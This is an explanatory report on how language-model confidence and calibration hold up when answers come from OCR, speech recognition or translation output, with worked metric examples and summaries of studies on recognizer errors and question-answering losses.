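# Language model confidence on text from OCR, speech recognition and machine translation

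## How the text reaches the model, and how confidence is measured

Many of the documents that people want to ask large language models about exist only as a scan, a recording or a text in another language, so applications often use another program to convert them before the model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reads them. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a scan into characters, automatic speech recognition converts a recording into a transcript, and machine translation converts a foreign text into a language that the user or the model handles better. All of these programs make mistakes, but the language model usually answers anyway. Many applications use an estimate of the model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person for checking. If that confidence stays high when the input is wrong, wrong answers go through unchecked.

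This report calls the OCR, speech recognition or translation program the upstream system, and also calls OCR and speech recognition programs recognizers. In a cascade, the language model receives only the text that the upstream system produced. A direct model instead takes the image or audio itself and answers without a separate transcript.

### From page, recording or foreign text to prompt

In the traditional OCR pipeline, as *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes it, a detection model finds the elements on the page, such as paragraphs and tables. The software crops and straightens each element, and recognition models turn the contents into characters. Some newer systems use one language model for all recognition, and some also use it for detection. The application then joins the pieces into a string and puts it in the answering model's prompt with the question.

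After OCR, the language model receives only the text, not the page image. A clerk looking at the page can see that a stain covers half a digit, but the model receives a 1 or a 7 that looks no different from any other character. Much of the layout is lost too. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which documents a large dataset of scanned books from Harvard Library, reports that words from tables, maps and illustrations are hard to represent coherently as plain text even when the OCR system transcribed them accurately. A number in a table can be transcribed correctly but lose the column heading that gave it meaning.

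With speech, a recognizer such as OpenAI's Whisper turns the audio into a sequence of words, and the language model answers from those words. The transcript leaves out tone, emotion and emphasis. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts a quantity on the loss. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to the task, and let $I$ be mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is

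$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

Because the recognizer computes $T$ from $A$ alone, the surplus cannot be negative. If the transcript is good enough, the surplus is close to zero for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. It is larger for sarcasm. But information in the audio helps only a model that can extract it. Billa compared direct speech models with cascades on accuracy and on agreement between their answers, but not on confidence. On sarcasm, the direct models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Ultravox scored 68.1% and 57.7%, and a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.0%.

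A translation system replaces the source sentence with one in the target language. The Spanish sentence *Vendió su casa* does not specify whether a man or a woman sold the house, or whose house it was. English more or less forces a choice, so the system might produce "She sold her house". If a language model receives only the English, its input identifies the seller as a woman and gives no sign that the translation system chose this.

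Cascades also usually drop the scores that most recognizers compute for their readings, because a plain string has no place for them unless the application makes one.

### Counting the upstream errors

For OCR and speech, the usual measure of upstream error is the character or word error rate (CER or WER). It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separates the transcript from the correct text, and divides by the length of the correct text. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, write it as

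$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{N_I + N_D + N_R}{N_D + N_R + N_K},$$

where the four terms count inserted, deleted, replaced and kept characters. WER is the same formula with words in place of characters.

Suppose a ledger reads "the ship left port on 17 June" and the OCR system produces "the sbip left port on 11 June". The correct text has 29 characters, including spaces, and 7 words. The two substitutions give a CER of 2/29, or 6.9%, and a WER of 2/7, or 28.6%. WER is usually higher than CER because, as *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) explains, one wrong character makes the whole word wrong.

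Both misreadings count as one substitution, so neither CER nor WER distinguishes them. But "sbip" is a visible error, broken text that a reader of the transcript could suspect. The "11" is a silent error, because it leaves a fluent sentence with the wrong date. If the question is when the ship left, only the silent error matters.

Figures from different studies are also only roughly comparable. Moe and Roald point out that researchers normalize text and split it into words in different ways, often without reporting how. For example, if a recognizer drops the full stop after "June", a program that splits at spaces counts a wrong word, but one that strips punctuation first does not. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) notes that CER can exceed 100% when the output is much longer than the correct text, so it also reports an average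 with each page's CER capped at 100%. *GutenOCR* (2026) keeps CER from exceeding 100% by dividing by the length of the longer string, which makes it a different measure with the same name.

Translation has no real equivalent, since a sentence can have many correct translations. Researchers score the output against a reference translation or use quality estimation, which predicts a translation's quality without a reference. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats this prediction as a usable confidence signal and notes that researchers seldom report it as a property of the translation model.

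### Where a model's confidence comes from

A model's confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The three common ways to get this estimate can give different results for the same answer.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. The product is the probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$:

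$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 have a product of 0.684 and a cube root of 0.88. Commercial services often withhold token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, a phrase like "the answer should be C" in the reasoning biases the probability of the final "C".

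The application can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer, with 25 standing for a random guess among four options. This method works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. Michael and colleagues found that on one of their tests, 91.4% of the confidence values from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

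A model's stated confidence also depends on how the application asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answers in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was in them. Six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families gave percentages 18 points higher, on average, when the answer was in their own turn. A smaller check on GPT-5.2 found a gap of 11 points.

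The third method runs the model several times and measures agreement. If seven of ten sampled answers match, the confidence is 0.7. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes variants that compare the answers' meaning as well as their wording, and notes that the approach needs a lot of computation.

In a cascade, the prompt $x$ contains the transcript, not the scan or recording. Each of these methods therefore estimates confidence in an answer to the transcript, and ten samples drawn from the same transcript all start from the same transcription errors.

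### From confidence to accepted answers

An application that uses confidence to filter answers accepts an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or calls in a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate among the accepted answers. A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence reaches the threshold. The rate of confident errors over all inputs is coverage times selective risk.

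Here are ten invented answers from each of two systems, in order of confidence. To make the systems easier to compare, both have the same ten confidence values and each gets seven answers right.

| Confidence | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | right |
| 0.96 | right | wrong |
| 0.94 | right | right |
| 0.92 | right | right |
| 0.91 | right | wrong |
| 0.87 | right | right |
| 0.76 | wrong | right |
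| 0.72 | right | right |
| 0.68 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.64 | wrong | right |

With a threshold of 0.80, each system answers six of the ten questions, a coverage of 60%. System A makes no confident errors. System B makes two, which is 20% of all questions and a third of the ones it answers. With the threshold raised to 0.95, B answers only two questions and gets one wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

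$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $N$ is the number of answers. Splitting the table at 0.80 gives an upper group of six answers with an average confidence of 0.93 and a lower group of four with an average of 0.70. For A, all six upper answers and one of the lower four are right, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.222. For B, four of the upper six and three of the lower four are right, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.263 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.178.

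So B, the system with the confident errors, has the better ECE. With ten groups of equal width instead of two, A stays at 0.222 and B rises to 0.268, which reverses the order. ECE is known to be sensitive to grouping, and ten answers are far too few for a stable value. A more serious problem is that ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which determines how well a threshold works. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and got 70% right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify its errors. Luo and colleagues conclude that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selection. Calibration is still useful in practice, because a threshold of 0.80 on calibrated confidence keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20% without tuning on labelled examples.

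AUROC measures the ranking directly, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each system has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A orders 20 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.95, and B orders 10 correctly, for 0.48. Adding the same amount to every confidence value would leave AUROC unchanged, so a system can have a high AUROC even if its confidence values are far too high.

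The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. Let $R_{(i)}$ be the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. Then

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)},$$

and lower is better. For A the first six terms are zero and the rest are 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives 0.08. B comes to 0.30. AURC mixes ranking with accuracy: a cascade that simply gets more answers wrong on noisy input will usually show a worse AURC even if its ranking is as good as before. An AURC therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it.

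### Calibration on clean text

Recent models tend to be overconfident on clean, typed questions, though the degree varies widely between models and tasks. Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were overconfident mainly on hard tests and showed some underconfidence on easy ones. In the ConfidenceBench test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, ECE for stated confidence ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.069.

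Part of the miscalibration comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used token probabilities to compare their six open-weight models before and after that training. Accuracy rose, but so did ECE, by an average of 0.158 in the chat format that users normally see.

Evidence on the newest systems is thin, partly because developers seldom publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry, which the model had picked because it gave itself at least an even chance of settling each one. Its stated chances of success had an AUROC of 0.714, which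 makes them useful for ranking the conjectures, though filtering by them would still let failures through. The result may not apply to questions about a scanned letter, which are very different from research problems.

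## Why a model can be sure of an answer to the wrong text

The overconfidence that researchers find on clean, typed questions comes from the model itself. A cascade adds a second source, because the transcript may not match the page or recording the user is asking about. That source would remain even if the model were perfectly calibrated on clean text.

### The argument from lost evidence

The argument has four premises:

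1. The model's confidence depends only on its prompt. If a crisp scan and a barely readable one produce the same transcript, the answers get the same confidence.
2. The user wants an answer that is right about the original. "What is the total on this invoice?" is a question about the figure printed on the invoice, not the figure in the OCR output.
3. An answer that is right about the text is sure to be right about the original only if the text is correct on the point in question.
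4. Some transcription errors leave no sign in the text.

After an error of this kind, the model's confidence will therefore be as high as if the transcript were correct. The first three premises hold for almost any cascade, so the argument mostly depends on how often the fourth holds.

The size of the effect is easy to write down. Let $T$ be the transcript and let $E$ be the event that $T$ is wrong on the point in question. The chance that the answer is right, given the transcript, is

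$$P(\text{right} \mid T) = P(\bar{E} \mid T)\,P(\text{right} \mid T, \bar{E}) + P(E \mid T)\,P(\text{right} \mid T, E),$$

where $\bar{E}$ means that the transcript is correct on that point. A model that takes the transcript at face value reports $P(\text{right} \mid T, \bar{E})$. Its overconfidence is the difference between the two:

$$P(E \mid T)\,\bigl[P(\text{right} \mid T, \bar{E}) - P(\text{right} \mid T, E)\bigr].$$

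The model's overconfidence is the chance of an upstream error $E$ times how much that error lowers accuracy. A model could correct for this by allowing for the possibility of $E$, but it would then have only $P(\text{right} \mid T)$, an average over all the scans that could have produced the transcript $T$. The user has one particular scan, and $T$ no longer contains the details that make that scan more or less trustworthy than average. Better calibration could therefore stop the model from being too confident on average, but it could not make the model rank accurate transcripts above inaccurate ones that look the same.

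### Visible and silent errors

An error like "sbip" for "ship" is easy to class as visible. Some errors are harder to class as visible or silent, because whether a reader could suspect them also depends on the rest of the text and on what the reader knows.

If an OCR system misreads an invoice total of 1,250.00 as 7,250.00, a reader who sees only the total can't detect the error, because both are ordinary amounts. If the transcript also lists the items and they add up to 1,250.00, any reader who does the sum can see the error. Misreading a 2 as a 3 in a date can turn 21 June into 31 June, which is obviously wrong because June has 30 days.

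A wrong name is harder to catch when it is also a real name. If "Marta Silva" becomes "María Silva", nothing looks wrong. Even if the correct name appears elsewhere in the document, a reader can't be sure whether the document mentions one person or two.

A dropped "not" is probably the worst case. "The tenant may not sublet the flat" becomes "The tenant may sublet the flat", which is grammatical but means the opposite. In a lease of 3,000 words, this adds about 0.03 percentage points to the word error rate. A reader could suspect the error only if another clause, such as a penalty for subletting, conflicts with the altered sentence.

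Some visible errors do no harm. A model can easily tell that the day in "Tbe meet1ng is on Thur5day" is Thursday. But in "The meeting is in Jule", the last word is one letter away from both "June" and "July". If the model answers "June" with high confidence, it hides the error from the person who receives the answer, who never sees "Jule". A language model that corrects the transcript before another model reads it can hide errors in the same way.

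### An invoice example

Suppose a recognizer reads the amount on an invoice correctly 90% of the time. The language model answers correctly 97% of the time when the text is right and never when it is wrong, but it reports 97% confidence in both cases.

Out of 1,000 invoices, 900 have the correct amount in the transcript, and the model gets 873 of those right. It gets the other 127 invoices wrong, 27 through its own mistakes and 100 because of the recognizer's. Its accuracy is 87.3% and its confidence is 97%, so it is overconfident by 9.7 points. The formula gives the same result: 0.10 × (0.97 − 0) = 0.097.

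An application with a 95% confidence threshold accepts all 1,000 answers, including the 127 errors. Whoever chose that threshold probably expected an error rate of 5% or less, but the actual rate is 12.7%. A 98% threshold would reject every answer. Because every answer has the same confidence, AUROC is 0.5. A test on clean text would not reveal any of this, since the model's 97% confidence would match its accuracy there.

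In the example, every misreading is silent. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 misreadings are visible and the model reports 50% confidence on those. The application then accepts 960 answers, of which 87 (9.1%) are wrong. The error rate is lower, but the application still accepts the answers based on the 60 silent misreadings, because the model reports 97% confidence on them.

### Objections

Language models are good at using context, which often makes errors visible. But the context has to be in the prompt, and many applications give the model only a few passages from a long document. Context also helps least with details that people often ask about, such as names and dates. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of OCR on historical documents, points out that these depend less on the surrounding text, which makes them more prone to plausible misreadings.

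A single error may not matter if the document repeats the information, in which case the term in square brackets in the formula is small. If an invoice shows the amount in three places and the recognizer reads each one correctly 90% of the time, at least two of the three readings are right 97.2% of the time if the errors are independent. Often they aren't, because if a 1 looks like a 7 in a certain typeface, it looks like a 7 in all three places. Errors unrelated to the question are also harmless, so a transcript with a high error rate can still support good answers, but many questions depend on a detail that appears only once.

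Finally, the model might learn how often transcripts are wrong and lower its confidence to match. In the invoice example, it would report 87.3% for every answer, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. A 95% threshold would reject all 1,000 answers, and an 85% threshold would accept them all, including the 127 errors.

Even the average is hard to get right, because error rates vary with the source. Suppose half the invoices are crisp scans, which the recognizer reads correctly 99% of the time, and half are faded faxes, for which the figure is 81%. The overall rate is still 90%, and a model that reports 87.3% is calibrated overall, but its accuracy is 96.0% on the crisp scans and 78.6% on the faxes. A person who looked at the pages would know which answers to distrust, but the model can't distinguish the two kinds of page if they produce similar text.

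### Why newer recognizers can make fluent mistakes

How much all this matters in practice depends on how many errors are silent, which in turn depends partly on how the recognizer works. Traditional OCR mostly fails by confusing similar shapes, which often produces non-words. Many newer recognizers are themselves language models that take an image or audio as input and generate the transcript token by token. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference. For an image or recording $X$,

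$$P(T \mid X) \propto P(X \mid T)\,P(T).$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate transcript $T$ fits the evidence, and the second measures how likely that text is in general. These recognizers don't compute the two factors separately, but they learn something like both in training. If the page is blurred, many candidates fit about equally well, so the recognizer chooses by $P(T)$, which favours fluent text. This helps when a smudged word is an ordinary one, but when the word is unusual, the recognizer tends to replace it with an ordinary word, and nothing in the output marks the error.

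The studies below examined this effect in OCR and speech recognition by measuring what recognizers produce. None measured the confidence of a language model answering from that output, so they are evidence for the fourth premise but don't directly test the conclusion.

### Plausible misreadings in OCR

Gardella and colleagues tested 17 open-source OCR systems on 175 page images from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection that dates mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten, and the scans are pure black and white with heavy noise. Four systems were traditional OCR programs, such as Tesseract and DocTR. The other 13 were vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. Ten of those were built for reading documents, and three were general-purpose models (Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniCPM-V 4.5). The researchers told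 the systems that accepted free-form instructions not to correct or invent text and to mark unreadable text as illegible.

By character error rate (CER), the usual measure, the best vision-language models did much better than traditional OCR programs. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional program, and 11.86% for Tesseract. Qwen's average CER was slightly higher than DocTR's, at 11.17% compared with 10.23%, because Qwen failed badly on a few pages.

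Four types of error recurred. Some transcripts left out large parts of the page or lapsed into repetition, often at long rows of dots. These failures raise the CER, and repetition is easy to see, but a reader of the transcript might not notice a missing paragraph.

Some models also corrected the original spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. "Avejas" is one letter away from both *abejas* (bees) and *ovejas* (sheep), so correcting it means choosing between them, and the transcript doesn't record that choice.

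The other two types are more serious. In a region with no recoverable text, most of the models wrote plausible words, despite an instruction to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same region, which suggests the words came from the models' training rather than the image. Some models also added names to lists of people, even where the text was clear. In some passages, models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. Most of these passages were clearly legible, so poor legibility can't fully explain the errors. Sometimes a model generates the more likely text even when the image contradicts it.

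A low CER can hide such errors. Changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" takes three edits. On a page of 2,000 characters, they add 0.15 percentage points to the CER, no more than a few missing commas would.

The study shows that these errors occur, but not how often, because its analysis of error types was qualitative. It also doesn't cover commercial services, since the researchers ran every model locally to protect the archive's privacy. They did not determine whether the recognizer tends to assign lower probabilities to invented text, which would make it possible to filter that text out.

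Their definition of a hallucination, plausible text with no support in the image, also differs from that of a silent error. They would class a blurred 1 read as a 7 as an ordinary recognition error, but both that and an invented name can be silent errors for a model that reads the transcript.

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced similar errors by editing photographs of signs. When they changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", models such as Qwen2-VL still gave the original words. They also built a 1,730-sample test that focuses on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and wrongly reported text, GPT-4o scored 45.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2 and people 96.8.

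These scores measure only accuracy, and the models are now old. The test also includes text that is partly hidden or low in contrast, so some of the gap comes from ordinary failures to read it. But further experiments point to a conflict between the image and the expected word. In two open-weight models, the layers that attended more to the text in the image were less likely to favour the wrong word. When Liu and colleagues mixed the output of the most attentive layer into the final one, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8. So the model apparently had some of the visual evidence it needed but didn't use it. Serial numbers and part codes are probably at similar risk, since they often look like a slightly wrong version of something more common.

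### Invented passages in speech transcripts

Speech recognizers sometimes produce whole sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in the spring of 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and the others were a control group. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right, then added a recipe step about softened butter in a mixing bowl.

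Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they contained things like violence and made-up relationships or health conditions. They contrast these passages with ordinary mishearings, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can easily correct. But when a man described how his wife had called the doctor for him, Whisper added a question about what kind of handicap "she" had. A language model that answers questions about the wife's health from this transcript would find a handicap mentioned there.

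The researchers looked for invented text by running each segment through Whisper twice and comparing the transcripts, because inventions usually changed from one run to the next. They missed any invention that came out the same both times, so 1.4% is probably too low. Differences between the two runs were evidence of an error, but in a cascade, a language model that receives only one transcript doesn't have that evidence.

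Whisper improved after the first tests. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that had produced inventions, and only 12 still did. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, found inventions in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts from October 2023. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. In both studies, long pauses made inventions more likely, which matters for medical uses. Mei and colleagues cite press reports that Nabla, a tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits.

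Neither study found invented text in the output of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. Their test of the other services was weak because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, and later work found the problem in other recognizers. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech recognition models and used GPT-4o mini to classify the errors. In one medical recording, the speaker said "probably i i had asthma" and a version of Meta's SeamlessM4T wrote "What about Erasmus?" The models invented text more often when the recordings were less like a standard set of audiobook recordings. The rate of invention was not closely related to WER, and some models with a low WER still invented text.

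Recordings with no speech give a cleaner test, because any text the recognizer produces is an error. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent recognizers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings. The rates for Whisper large-v3 are higher but vary widely between studies. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9%.

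Part of the difference comes from the choice of audio and what counts as output. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures are 100%. Zolkepli turned off Whisper's temperature fallback, which retries doubtful output, so applications that use the fallback may see lower rates.

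Most recordings that people transcribe consist largely of speech, so these figures don't mean that most Whisper transcripts contain invented text. Zolkepli also searched existing audio collections for clips whose transcripts contained long repetitions, or words where a separate program detected no voice. Such clips made up 54.7% of a collection of noisy YouTube audio, 0.41% of clips from podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech, and 0.01% of clips of curated read speech. Because the rates vary so much, an average error rate would be of little use to a language model without information about the recording.

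Many of the inventions are also easy to spot. Whisper often outputs stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching". Atwany and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute these to YouTube content in its training data. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognize and filter out most inventions in transcripts of speech. This seems right for a video sign-off in the middle of a fairy tale, and lists of common phrases can catch some of the rest automatically. The argument is less convincing for the wife's handicap, which fits a conversation about doctors.

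Filters and retraining can also remove real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper trained on extra non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for an unmodified OpenAI model. Missing speech can also go unnoticed, like the dropped "not" in the lease.

Zolkepli writes that when a recognizer invents a plausible sentence over silence, "nothing downstream can tell the difference". That holds for text that fits its context, but it is too strong for the stock phrases. Aparin and colleagues found a difference inside the recognizer. A linear boundary on the activations of Whisper's audio encoder, which processes the sound before any text exists, could separate the non-speech clips that led to invented text from those that didn't. By adjusting those activations, they cut the rate of inventions for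 large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. So Whisper's encoder holds evidence that a passage may be invented, but the transcript doesn't include it.

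## Answers drawn from scanned and historical documents

One way to measure the harm from OCR errors is to ask a model the same question twice, once with corrected text and once with the raw OCR output. Since only the text changes, any drop in the score comes from the OCR. Researchers have run this comparison on tens of thousands of questions, but they measured accuracy, not confidence. The confidence figures come from direct models.

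### Historical books and newspapers

Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, collected 50,079 questions about historical documents in English, French and German. The documents come from a 2019 competition on correcting OCR output, so each one has a raw OCR text and a corrected version. (An earlier version of the paper counts about 60,000 questions, because it includes 10,000 English ones from a separate newspaper dataset.)

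The researchers generated the questions automatically from the corrected text. For each language, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 70B on existing question sets. The model first picked out short passages that could serve as answers, such as names, dates and places, then wrote a question for each. The researchers dropped duplicates and questions with very long answers.

Using correct spellings in the questions probably makes the test a little easier. In one German passage, the OCR system turned *Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft*, the word for a legislative delegation, into *Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft*. The question uses the correct spelling, which gives the model a hint about the garbled word. A user who already knows the word would give the same hint, but a user looking for a name they don't know couldn't.

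Six open-weight models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B, a Mixtral model, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B. They often replied in full sentences, so few replies matched the reference answer exactly, even with corrected text. A more useful score, Contains, measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply. The table shows Contains scores for Llama 3.3 70B, and its last column gives the range of losses across all six models.

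| Language | Questions | Mean CER | Mean WER | Contains, corrected text | Contains, raw OCR | Relative loss, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 875 | 12.5% | 30.5% | 63.9 | 50.4 | 16–23% |
| French | 10,004 | 5.2% | 19.0% | 54.0 | 43.2 | 19–22% |
| German | 39,200 | 28.2% | 87.1% | 17.7 | 6.2 | 59–66% |

Every model lost accuracy in every language. The typical loss was about a fifth in both English and French, although the average character error rate was more than twice as high in English. This comparison is rough because the English questions cover only 123 paragraphs. Model size didn't help much. In English, Llama 3.1 8B lost 19% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 21%.

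The German scores are low even with corrected text, probably partly because the German reference answers average 5.6 words, compared with 2.1 in English, and a longer string is less likely to appear word for word. The raw German text is also very poor. Piryani and colleagues suggest that one cause is the long s of older print (ſ), which is easy to misread as an f or an l. Some of these errors are hard to notice because they produce another real word, as when *ſein* ("to be") becomes *fein* ("fine").

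An answer can lose points for a copied misspelling even when it is correct in substance. Asked who had read out the delegation's report, a model answered "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying the OCR system's misspelling of *Bürgermeister* (mayor). A string comparison can mark this as a failure, but the reader still learns the name and can see the typo. If the OCR system had changed "Mousson" to another surname, the score would also have fallen, and the reader would have had no warning.

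BERTScore, which compares the answer and the reference using a language model's numerical representations of their words, tolerates small differences in spelling. It fell by at most 9.2% in English, 1.8% in French and 8.7% in German, much less than the Contains score did. So the answers stayed close to the right ones in wording and subject, even when they no longer contained the right string. Either copied typos or a single wrong digit in an answer would produce this pattern.

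### Which errors do the most damage

The same study sorted the documents into low, medium and high groups by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, then compared Gemma 2 27B's BERTScore across the groups. In English and French, the score fell as errors became more frequent, and substitutions lowered it the most. Insertions made little difference until there were many of them, when the score dropped sharply. Deletions also had little effect at low levels, but at high levels they lowered the score about as much as substitutions did.

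The German result is unclear. The researchers write that substitutions did less harm in German, because a long compound word can still be recognized despite a wrong letter, but elsewhere they write that substitutions and deletions caused the steepest decline. The groups also don't separate the error types, since a page with many substitutions usually has many other errors.

The levels are also relative to each language. By overall CER, the high group starts at 5.6% for French, 12.4% for English and 27.6% for German. A German document with a CER of 20% would be in the low group, although its error rate is higher than that of many English documents in the high group.

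The researchers tested correcting the text before the questions were answered, using Gemma 2 27B as the corrector on 500 questions per language. In English, exact matches rose from 9.0% to 12.2%, but Contains fell from 45.6 to 42.8. Contains also fell in French, from 41.4 to 29.6, and in German, from 5.6 to 3.4. Correcting the answer instead of the text also gave lower Contains scores than using the raw text with no correction.

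The study doesn't establish why correction failed. The model may have modernized old spellings, which would have lowered its score without misleading anyone. But it may also have replaced damaged words with plausible wrong ones, making visible errors hard to notice.

### Losses in search and losses in reading

A large archive doesn't fit in a prompt, so many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component called a retriever finds the passages that seem most relevant to the question, and the language model answers from those. OCR errors can cause the retriever to miss the right passage, or mislead the model even when the retriever finds it.

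To separate these effects, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, built OHRBench, a set of 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images. The pages come from textbooks, newspapers, manuals, academic papers, and legal, financial and administrative documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions from corrected versions of the pages, and the researchers removed any that a model could answer without the document.

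The evaluation had three tests. The retrieval test measured how much of the passage containing the answer appeared in the top two search results. The generation test gave the model the right page and scored its answer by F1. The overall test ran retrieval and then generation. The scores below are averages over two retrievers and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B.

| Source of the text | Retrieval | Generation | Overall |
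|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best of the OCR systems, retrieval and generation scores each fell by about 15%. The overall score fell by 14%, or 5 points.

Much of the loss came from charts and other material that an OCR system can't easily turn into text. With MinerU, the generation score fell only from 49.4 to 45.9 for plain-text questions but from 47.0 to 9.7 for chart questions, because MinerU doesn't convert charts. A model that receives a page without its chart might notice that a number it needs is missing, whereas a misread number in a sentence leaves no gap to notice.

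The amount of error in the text was a poor predictor of its usefulness. MinerU's output was closer to the corrected text than Marker's (an edit distance of 0.24 versus 0.28), yet Marker's led to better retrieval. To find out which errors matter, Zhang and colleagues separated semantic noise, meaning recognition errors that change the content, from formatting noise, which adds or changes markup without changing the content. Examples of formatting noise are bold commands, extra spaces in formulas, and a table in HTML instead of Markdown.

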